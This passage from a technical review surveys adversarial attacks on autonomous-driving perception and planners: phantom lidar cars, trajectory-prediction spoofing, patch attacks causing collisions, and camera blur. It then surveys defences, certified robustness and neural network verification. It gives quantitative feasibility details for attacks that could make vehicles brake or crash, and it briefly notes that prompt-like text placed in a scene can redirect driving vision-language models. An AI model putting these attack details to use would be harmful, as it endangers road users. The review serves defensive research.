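The memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB describes one pattern that hides a stop sign and another that creates a false one. In the white-box setting, the hiding pattern worked in about three times as many images as the false-sign pattern. Once the calculation includes memory, however, hiding succeeds 45.1% of the time and the false sign 87.6%. On unseen models, the figures are 12.4% and 64.2%. A team that compares only model-level rates would therefore defend first against hiding, which is the less successful attack when memory is included.

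Memory does not fully explain why the stickers failed on the road. C1 has no memory of this kind, yet no attack fooled it, while C2 has one and was the only car to miss a sign. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor, and their evidence supports no stronger claim. Many of the failures probably occurred because the stickers did not carry over to the cars' detectors.

### From a phantom car to the brakes

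Sign memory is one buffer in one driving function, whereas *SoK* covers driving as a whole, organising 121 papers on sensor attacks in a graph. The nodes are attacks, errors inside the software and physical consequences such as a collision, and the arrows between them carry conditions. An attack affects braking only if it meets the condition on every arrow in the path. The survey also rates each error by criteria that include how precisely the attacker controls it, how continuous it is and how far from the vehicle it occurs.

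The survey's main example is a phantom car created with false lidar returns. On the most direct path to a dangerous action, the lidar detector reports a vehicle, the fusion stage accepts it and the planner brakes hard. The planner does this only if the phantom is close enough to require an immediate response. The attack often fails here because, according to *SoK*, it is difficult to place a phantom within 5 m of a vehicle that has a modern lidar and a robust detector.

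Geometry explains much of the difficulty of faking a nearby car. A lidar sends its pulses at fixed angles, so the number of points on an object is inversely proportional to the square of its distance. A car that returns 200 points at 30 m returns about 7,200 at 5 m, more than the 4,200 that attackers have managed to inject with a laser. The car also fills an angle of about 20 degrees at 5 m, compared with 3.4 degrees at 30 m, and a spoofing device covers only a narrow angle. At 50 km/h, however, a phantom 20 m ahead already requires full braking, so fast vehicles are easier to stop this way than the 5 m figure suggests.

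Another path avoids the problem by going through trajectory prediction. The attacker places the phantom farther away and moves it a little in each scan. The tracker turns the movement into a speed, and the prediction module extends it into the future. If the phantom shifts sideways by δ during a tracking window of length Δ, a simple constant-speed prediction over a horizon H moves it by

H · δ / Δ.

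Suppose the phantom is 25 m ahead in the next lane, and the attacker shifts it 0.5 m towards the victim's lane in half a second. With a three-second horizon, the software multiplies this error by six and predicts a shift of 3 m, which puts most of the phantom in the victim's lane. The planner may brake for a car that seems about to cut in, although the attacker never had to create anything at close range.

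This path needs less power than a close phantom but more control, because the attacker must sustain the phantom over many scans and move it smoothly. *SoK* describes this as achievable with existing spoofing methods, but its experiments covered other paths. It also cites an attack on trajectory prediction in which fooling the predictor for six images in a row was much harder than fooling it once.

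Those experiments show how the usual buffers can make things worse. They used recorded drives and a typical set of open-source modules:

- When a nearby car's label flipped to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker deleted the car and started a new track. The new track was too short for a prediction, so the planner would have had no forecast for a vehicle right beside it.
- When the lidar data arrived one second late, the fusion stage combined mismatched views and missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. A system that trusted the camera alone would have avoided this error.
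- When the car's estimate of its own position was wrong by less than a metre, the prediction module wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

These are demonstrations on selected scenes. They were not closed-loop, since no vehicle acted on the errors.

Production-grade software may also stop errors that such research pipelines let through. Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths each object's path before predicting its motion. Researchers have attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Apollo also makes no prediction for an object that is barely moving. *SoK* points out that this would block a published attack in which small errors in a parked car's position make the software predict that the car will drive off.

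Two experts built each graph by hand, and 15 researchers in vehicle security reviewed a sample. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how they represent uncertainty. The graphs can help find the step at which an attack is likely to fail, but they do not give the attack's probability of success.

### Planners trained end to end

The survey leaves out end-to-end planners, in which one network, or several trained together, turns sensor data directly into a planned path. Such a planner may have no separate tracker to reject a one-off detection and no explicit rule for ignoring a slow object. It may learn equivalent behavior from its training data, but an engineer cannot identify the component responsible for it.

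*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) used a method called DERAIL to attack four planners of this type, DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. Each planner converts camera images into a map of features seen from above, scores a set of candidate paths (20 in DiffusionDrive and between 4,096 and 16,384 in GTRS), and outputs the path with the highest score. No later step checks that path for collisions.

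Because the planner picks one path from a list, a small disturbance can have a large effect. If a safe path scores 0.52 and an unsafe one 0.48, lowering the first score and raising the second by slightly more than 0.02 each makes the planner choose the unsafe path. The output then jumps to a different manoeuvre instead of changing gradually. DERAIL uses white-box access to search for image changes that favour paths with fast forward motion, large sideways movement or abrupt changes of speed.

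In the digital version, the attack changed each front-camera pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. DiffusionDrive's planned paths then led to a collision in 38.4% of scenes, up from 1.0%. For the other three planners, the collision rate rose from 7.9–11.3% to 25.8–50.7%. Aiming directly at unsafe motion caused many more collisions than maximising the planners' training error, as an older attack did. With the same pixel limit, the older attack produced collision rates of only 7.5% to 30.8% across the four planners.

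An attacker outside the car would need something like the patch attack. The researchers optimised one patch for each recorded drive and pasted it onto the nearest vehicle in the images, 5 to 10 m ahead. The table compares this patch with one of random colours. Time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, and it counts as unsafe below the benchmark's threshold.

| Planner | Collisions: none / random / attack patch | Unsafe time to collision: none / random / attack patch |
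|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% | 4.9% / 7.1% / 22.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% | 9.5% / 9.3% / 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% | 2.7% / 2.6% / 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% | 0.8% / 1.0% / 2.6% |

DiffusionDrive's unsafe rate rose from 4.9% to 22.8%, but the other planners' rates rose much less. The setting also favoured the attacker, who tested each patch on the same drive used to optimise it and never had to print it. Bouzidi and colleagues report patch success rates of 51% to 69%, but they count any drop in the driving score as a success. Random patches reached 42% to 55% by the same measure, so the collision figures are more informative.

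These tests were not closed-loop in the sense used here, although the paper's supplement uses that term for its scoring. The planner receives one set of images and outputs a path. A simulator then moves a model car along that path and checks it against the recorded traffic. The planner never gets a new image from its changed position, so it can't correct a bad path or make it worse.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, ran closed-loop tests of two end-to-end planners, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. The attacks used no knowledge of the planners and disturbed only the cameras, leaving lidar and the other sensors intact. One attack imitates loud sound that shakes a camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture. Another adds ghost objects through small pixel changes, and a third imitates electromagnetic interference that draws coloured strips across the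 image.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. The simulator produced 20 images a second, and the blur had these effects:

| Blurred images | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
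| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

The collisions in some runs can be worked out from the penalties. With every fourth image blurred, Transfuser completed the route with a penalty of 0.18, which can only be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, where 0.5 is for hitting a pedestrian and each 0.6 is for hitting a vehicle. These three collisions happened even though the other images were clear and the lidar was undisturbed. A tracker that carried objects across single bad images might have helped, but the test did not include one for comparison.

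The smaller differences are unreliable because each planner drove a single route of 1,130 m. Under medium interference, Transfuser scored a perfect 100 with every fourth image disturbed and 21.6 with every eleventh. Interfuser did better in several attacked runs than in its undisturbed run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The collapse under continuous blur occurred in both planners and is far larger than this variation. Continuous blur is also the least subtle attack, more like blinding the camera than showing it a deceptive sign.

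Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts the network's driving commands, and Sahu and colleagues credit the controller for Interfuser's generally smaller losses. That fits the results for DERAIL, whose targets had no check after the scoring step. But Interfuser also differs from Transfuser in other ways, including its slower driving, so the comparison cannot isolate the controller's effect. Even with the controller, Interfuser completed only 9% of the route under continuous blur.

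## How robust can the perception model itself be made?

Trackers and safety controllers limit the damage after an attacker has fooled the perception model, but developers can also try to make the model itself harder to fool. One approach trains the model on attacks, which leaves it as fast as before but gives no assurance that a stronger attack will fail. Another runs the model in a way that allows a mathematical proof about its output that holds against every attack within a stated limit. These limits are narrow, and the best proofs slow the model down considerably.

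### Training on attacks

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average error L(f_θ(x), y) small over a set of labelled images. Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst version that the attacker could produce:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over d in D of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ].

The inner maximum represents the attacker's choice of d, and the outer minimum represents the developer's choice of θ. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so the training program approximates it for each batch of images. It starts from a random change d within D and takes K steps (often about ten) of projected gradient descent to increase the error that d causes. It then holds d fixed and adjusts θ to reduce the error on the altered images.

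An adversarial training step takes K + 1 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one for an ordinary step. With K = 10, a training run that would have taken one day takes eleven. The finished network needs no extra computation to run.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and a linear model shows one reason. Let the model compute a score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from the pixels and answer "pedestrian" if the score is positive. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε does most harm by moving every pixel against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

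ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose an attacker can change each input value by up to ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The score of a model that adds up 10,000 faint cues, each with a weight of 0.01, can then fall by 3.1, while the score of a model that relies on one pixel with a weight of 1 can fall by only 0.03. Adversarial training therefore makes a model rely less on faint cues, even though they carry real information in ordinary images.

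RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of these models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections. Its last column gives the average accuracy lost on ordinary images, counting only hardened models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of exactly the same design.

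| Images | Largest change per pixel | Most robust model, ordinary images | Same model, attacked images | Best ordinary model, ordinary images | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

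An ordinary classifier gets almost every attacked image wrong in such tests, so 62.1% on ImageNet is a large gain. But changes a person would hardly notice still turn about a fifth of that model's correct answers into wrong ones. Hardening now reduces accuracy on ordinary images less than it used to. Hardened ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on these images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so it may be missing better models.

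These scores are for photographs that mostly show a single object, with small changes spread over the whole picture. A sticker changes a few pixels completely, so it exceeds both limits in the table. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training has held up against adaptive attacks, but robustness to one type of change does not carry over to another, and the method scales poorly to large models.

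### Why many defences failed

Many other defences did well in their designers' tests and failed soon afterwards, often because of a fault researchers call obfuscated gradients. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before the network classifies the image. A tiny change in brightness then almost never alters the rounded image, so the computed gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The test shows near-perfect robustness, but the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient and restoring it to check the result.

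*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts how researchers have repeatedly broken published defences over the years. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten published methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Anish Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and they at least partly circumvented all seven. Florian Tramèr and colleagues then used similar methods to break thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020.

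An adaptive test has to target the whole defence, including any step that cleans or randomises the image. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such tests in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it as also recommending that testers use several different kinds of attack and verify that each has converged, meaning that further steps no longer help it. AutoAttack makes both easier. It combines two versions of projected gradient descent with a search for the smallest successful change and an attack that uses no gradients. But it uses the same settings for every defence, so its result is only an upper limit on a model's robustness.

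Another check is to enlarge D until the attacker can replace the whole picture. Accuracy should then fall to zero. If it does not, the attack is faulty.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for language models, argues that tests should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. The same applies to cars, since an attacker could spend weeks computing one sticker and then use it against every car of the same model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many evaluations still use unverified attack code, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets, any of which can make a defence look stronger than it is.

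A recent case comes from privacy defences that aim to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes how designers of these defences changed the gradients that the attacks depend on but still tested with fixed attacks and settings. Some of the apparent privacy may therefore have been an artefact of the tests, much as apparent robustness was in 2018.

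### Randomised smoothing

Certified robustness avoids this contest because a valid proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Randomised smoothing is widely used to get such proofs for large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the version given here in 2019.

The defence adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise on every pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Suppose the network answers y on a noisy copy with probability p > ½. An attacker then changes the image by d, which has size r = ‖d‖₂. We want to know how far this change can lower the probability of y.

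Let A be the set of all images that the network labels y. Noise centred on the original image x lands in A with probability p, and the attack moves the centre to x + d. We know nothing else about A, so we assume the worst. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the worst A has a flat boundary at right angles to d, with A on the side away from the attack. For A to have probability p, this boundary must lie at a distance s · Φ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The attack moves the centre r closer to the boundary, so the probability of y is still at least

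Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s ).

This is more than ½ as long as r is smaller than

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. No change to the input smaller than R can alter the majority answer, whatever method the attacker uses to find the change.

A sticker can change an image by far more than the certified radius of 1.16. A colour patch of 50 × 50 pixels contains 7,500 values, and if each can move from 0 to 1, the patch can change the image by √7,500 = 86.6, about 75 times the radius. Even turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds the radius, with a change of √3 = 1.73. The certificate is more useful against faint changes, but a change of 1.16 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is less than 1/255 per value, compared with the 4/255 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet.

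Running time is also an obstacle, because the defence has to estimate p from samples. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 requires 688 noisy copies of the image, and the network must give all of them the same label. At 20 camera images a second, the network would have to run 13,760 times a second. The guarantee also covers only the label of one image, so the car's behaviour requires a separate proof about the whole control loop.

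### Certificates for patches

Other certificates deal directly with stickers by assuming that the attacker can change pixels in any way, but only within one region of limited size. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks and compares the network's predictions. The masks are arranged in a grid so that at least one completely covers any patch up to the assumed size, wherever the attacker puts it. For a patch p pixels wide and masks spaced s pixels apart, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide.

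The developer tests a clean image by applying every possible pair of masks, and certifies the image if the network outputs the correct label y every time. This is enough because if an attacker adds a patch and a mask m covers it, m hides the patch from the network, which then outputs y whatever second mask the defence adds.

In operation, the defence first applies each mask alone. If all the answers agree, they must be y, because m is one of the masks and gives y. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. It accepts the minority answer only if no second mask changes it. A wrong answer fails this test, because adding m changes it to y. If y is in the minority, it passes with m as the first mask, and the defence returns it. If y is in the majority, no minority answer passes, and the defence returns the majority answer, y.

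The proof requires the network to recognise the object with any two masks applied, which is difficult for traffic signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German signs with a grid of 36 masks, which gives 666 masked copies of each image (36 with one mask and 630 with two). With two ordinarily trained networks, the defence certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. On the smaller network, a single mask near the edge produced an error rate of about 3%, but one over the centre produced 50–59%, because it hid the symbol or the digits. None of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified.

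Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of masks, half the time choosing one mask from the middle of the grid. This left the proof unchanged and raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence running, the larger network's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Its accuracy under a patch attack was 85.7%, compared with 74.6% without this training, but the attack was not adaptive because it targeted the undefended network. The certified figure of 60.0% is safer, since no patch within the limit can push accuracy below it on these images. They tested 2,000 images that each showed one sign, trained each network once, and added all the patches digitally.

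A certificate's usefulness depends largely on the patch size it assumes. In the traffic-sign test, the patch could cover 2.4% of the image, which is a square with sides of about 12 cm on a 75 cm stop sign that fills the picture. If the real patch is larger, it may not fit under any of the masks, and the proof fails. The certificate also assumes a single patch, so it does not apply to the well-known stop-sign attack of 2017 and 2018, which used several stickers. Developers could choose larger masks, but these hide more of the sign and leave fewer images certified. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels, also requires developers to estimate the patch size in advance.

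### Speed and guarantees on the road

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, measured how much time these guarantees cost. Their faster defence begins with a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch p pixels wide can then affect at most

(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up,

features in each direction, where r is the width of the area that a feature depends on and s the spacing between features. For example, a 32-pixel patch affects at most 6 features across if r = 17 and s = 8. The defence runs this large network once and applies the masks to its features, so that only a small final stage has to run many times. The table shows results on ImageNet for one patch covering 2% of the image, using a single workstation graphics card.

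| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, intermediate version | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

In the braking example, PatchCleanser would process about three images in the available 1.4 seconds instead of 27. The intermediate version of PatchCURE is fast enough for a camera that takes 20 images a second, but it loses 13 points of certified accuracy. A car's computer also has to run other tasks and usually process images from several cameras, so the fastest version may be the only practical one.

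*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 2% patch, using a single round of masks, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The masks cover every possible patch position six times. If the classifier's answers on the masked copies disagree, the defence returns the class with exactly six votes, or the majority class if no class has six. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote returns the right class. Suppose the six masks over the patch give the right answer, a seventh hides enough of the patch to give it too, and all the others give the same wrong answer. The right class then has seven votes and no class has six, so the defence returns the wrong class by majority. Until someone closes this gap, the 75.5% is not guaranteed. The promised speed is also doubtful, because by the paper's formula these settings require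 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies of each image, more than the 666 in the traffic-sign test.

PatchCleanser's certificate also cannot be verified in operation. The developer issues it for a clean test image with a known label, but a car has only an unlabeled image that may already contain a patch. Running the same check on that image does not help, because a patch that fools the network will always fail it. The network gives the wrong answer on the unmasked image and the right one when a mask covers the patch. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label when the check fails.

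*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using up to four masks at once. Its certificate shows that the answer would be the same for every image that differs from the current one by a single patch. The clean image is one of these, since restoring the original pixels is also a one-patch change, so both images must get the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the network can misread clean images too.

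The team attacked 500 ImageNet images digitally. Among those that fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned a correct and certified label for 35.1% with a patch 16 pixels wide (0.5% of the image) and for 24.8% with a patch 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE cannot certify any of these images. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That is too slow for the car in the braking example, which would pass its last safe moment to brake before it had certified a single image.

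### Object detectors

Guarantees are weaker for detectors, which must find the sign or pedestrian, than for classifiers, whose certificates assume it has already been found. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, blanks out one side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on what remains. Some of these masked images exclude the adversarial patch but still show enough of the object to detect. The defence then merges the boxes from all the masked images with those from the full image. It does not require the patch's size or shape, though the developer must assume a size to calculate the guarantee.

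ObjectSeeker tested its defense on the detector YOLOR, set to find 80% of the objects in VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Against a patch covering 1% of the image, the defense guaranteed detection of 58.9% of objects if the patch was far from them, 46.7% if it was close, and 18.0% if it could be on the object itself. On COCO, a harder collection, the last figure was 15.5%. The lowest figures are the most relevant because an attacker who can put a sticker on the object will do so. The defense reduced accuracy on ordinary images by only about one point.

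In these tests, any overlap between the reported box and the real object counted as a detection, but a planner that estimates distance from the box needs a closer match. The guarantee also covers only attacks that hide objects. The defence may make it easier for an attacker to create a phantom object, because it can accept a box that appears in just one half-image.

Other researchers harden detectors by adversarial training, which does not guarantee robustness. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors on patches combined with small changes elsewhere in the image, so that the detectors also resist attacks they were not trained on, such as textures printed over a whole object. Against one recent texture, detection accuracy was 29.7% better than with earlier defences. A fair test would let the attacker design new patches for the hardened detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object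 Detectors* (2026) alternately improves the attacker and the detector in its experiments.

Physical tests of defences are much rarer than physical tests of attacks. The patch results above, certified or not, come from digital images. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 phone photographs of 30 printed patches, taken at 3, 6 and 9 m, from different angles and in five levels of light. Two defences that find and remove the patch, LGS and NAPGuard, worked on the printed versions. PAD, which had done well on digital images, fell behind several others because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. In a car, this defence could make the detector miss a pedestrian even with no attacker present. The longest test distance, 9 m, is less than half the 20.7 m that the car in the braking example needs to stop.

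### Lidar and vision-language models

For lidar, the set D consists of points that an attacker can add or delete, and a limit on pixel changes has no direct equivalent. Training on shape alone cannot teach a detector to reject a phantom car copied from a recording, but phantoms often fail to block the laser beams behind them as a real car would. The 2020 study *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* used this difference to train a more robust detector, which reduced the success rate of the researchers' own injection attack from about 80% to about 2.3%. Attackers can now inject many more points than in 2020, so the result needs repeating against current equipment.

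The evidence is thinnest for vision-language models that drive. Adversarial training can teach such a model to resist small pixel changes, but an attacker can also use an ordinary, legible sign with the words "Safe to land", and making the model worse at reading would defeat the purpose of using it. Developers can try to train the model to ignore instructions in the scene, as they do for chatbots that read untrusted web pages. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences of that kind in language models. A driving model also has to obey some of the text it sees, such as a stop sign or a flagger's board, and an attacker can imitate either.

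## What can be proved about a neural network in a control loop?

Neural network verification proves properties of the network itself, whereas smoothing and patch certificates cover the combined output for many altered copies of an image. An engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a requirement on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the output meets the requirement for every input in X. The verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output breaks the requirement), or runs out of time. X usually contains too many inputs to test one at a time, so the verifier computes bounds that enclose every output the network can produce from X.

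### Bounding every output

Many networks consist of weighted sums followed by the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with two such neurons:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x).

Suppose that y must stay below 0.3 for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.2, and y lies between 0 and 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The true maximum of y is 0.2, because the two ReLU outputs are never positive for the same x. The interval method adds their largest values even though one occurs at x = 0.6 and the other at x = 0.4.

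Splitting the range at 0.5 gives a bound tight enough to prove the requirement. From 0.4 to 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 0.2, and from 0.5 to 0.6 the roles are reversed, so y ≤ 0.2 in both halves.

Linear bound propagation avoids some of this splitting by keeping each bound as a function of x. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the lines for both neurons gives

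y ≤ 0.5(2x − 1) + 0.1 + 0.5(1 − 2x) + 0.1 = 0.2.

The terms in x cancel, and the bound is exact without a split. In a larger network, the lines leave some slack at each neuron, so verifiers compute linear bounds, split where the bounds are too loose, and repeat, a method called branch and bound. Only neurons whose input could be either positive or negative need splitting, but 30 of them can produce 2³⁰ cases, about a billion.

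### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known success is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 neural networks to choose among five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn to one side. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The networks score each advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

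*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods, and tested it on the ACAS Xu prototype. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that everything in such a network except the activation functions is linear, and standard algorithms solve linear constraints easily. The either-or choice at each ReLU makes the number of cases grow exponentially. Reluplex therefore solves the linear constraints first and lets some ReLU constraints be temporarily violated. It then repairs the violations and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs fail. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), the method can often disregard many of the ReLUs.

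The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three current verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the requirement held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

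The problem was small enough to solve because the network had five inputs and 300 neurons. It was just as important that engineers could write the requirements down. One requirement is roughly that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each condition in that requirement is an inequality on an input or output.

The proofs assume that the five input numbers are correct. If an attacker shifts the aircraft's estimate of its own position, the network receives a valid but false input. The proof still holds, but the network can give the right advisory for an encounter that is not happening.

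### Network sizes in the 2025 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* listed a seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon, but the results here are from 2025, when seven tools competed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on a graphics card with branch and bound. It settled 2,575 of about 2,700 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on some tasks from both tracks.

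| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
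| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

These results do not estimate how often a network is robust. For the two small-photograph tasks and the transformers, the designers removed problems that a basic method could already prove, and for the transformers they also removed those where an attack succeeded. The traffic-sign task used only three images per network, each tested with five limits on the pixel changes. Of the 45 cases, α,β-CROWN proved none robust and found a counterexample in 43. These networks were unusual because their weights or activations were restricted to two values, so the result may not apply to ordinary sign classifiers.

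VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 problem. Some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons on one side of zero. The number of undecided neurons, those that could fall on either side, matters more than the size of the network. One competition task demonstrates this using networks rewritten to have more undecided neurons while computing exactly the same function. The winner settled 78% of that task's problems, and the next best tool settled 35%.

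A verifier is also software and can be wrong. The organisers included 50 problems with a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. Another tool, NNV, has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems that used the photographs with 100 classes, and 19 of these proofs were wrong when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors. Such errors can also make a counterexample work on one computer and fail on another. Kaulen and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

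### Following the whole loop

Reachability analysis bounds where a vehicle could end up after many decisions, which none of these tasks does. It starts from a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. The verifier bounds every command the network could give in those states, then uses the vehicle's equations of motion to compute a set containing every state the vehicle could reach by the next command. It repeats this until a chosen end time. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe until then from every starting state.

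Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose a car is at most 1 m from the centre of its lane, and its steering removes half of the offset x at each step:

next offset = x + u, with u = −0.5x.

The true offset halves at each step and is below 1 mm after ten steps. An interval method records only that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so it allows a car on the far right to be paired with the steering command for a car on the far left. It therefore places the next offset between −1.5 and 1.5, and after ten steps the bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 m.

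Better tools keep the command as a function of the state, u = −0.5x ± δ, where δ bounds how far the network departs from a straight line. The bound r on the offset then becomes 0.5r + δ at each step. With δ = 5 cm, r settles at 10 cm. But δ is small only if the set is small, since a network that is nearly linear over a few centimetres may not be over several metres. Tools therefore split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyse each separately. Halving every side of a four-dimensional set gives 16 boxes, and halving them again gives 256.

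*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) compared four reachability tools on 12 control problems. In one problem, a car travelling at about 30 m/s follows another that is 79 to 100 m ahead and suddenly slows down. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the following car's acceleration. Each tool took at most about three seconds to prove that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s.

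A drone with 12 state variables was much harder to verify. The tools had to prove that it reaches a chosen height and stays there, from starting positions and speeds that could each vary by 0.4 either way. CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem. The simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's enclosure kept growing until it was useless.

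How developers train a controller affects how easy it is to verify. For a small robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. But all the controllers in the comparison had at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than a perception network.

Closed-loop analysis can also find dangers that a requirement on single outputs misses. Sasaki and colleagues studied a simplified relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot descending towards an aircraft about 130 feet below. They checked whether the two aircraft would stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved this for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always made the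 worst permitted choice, the tools could prove it only at 19.5.

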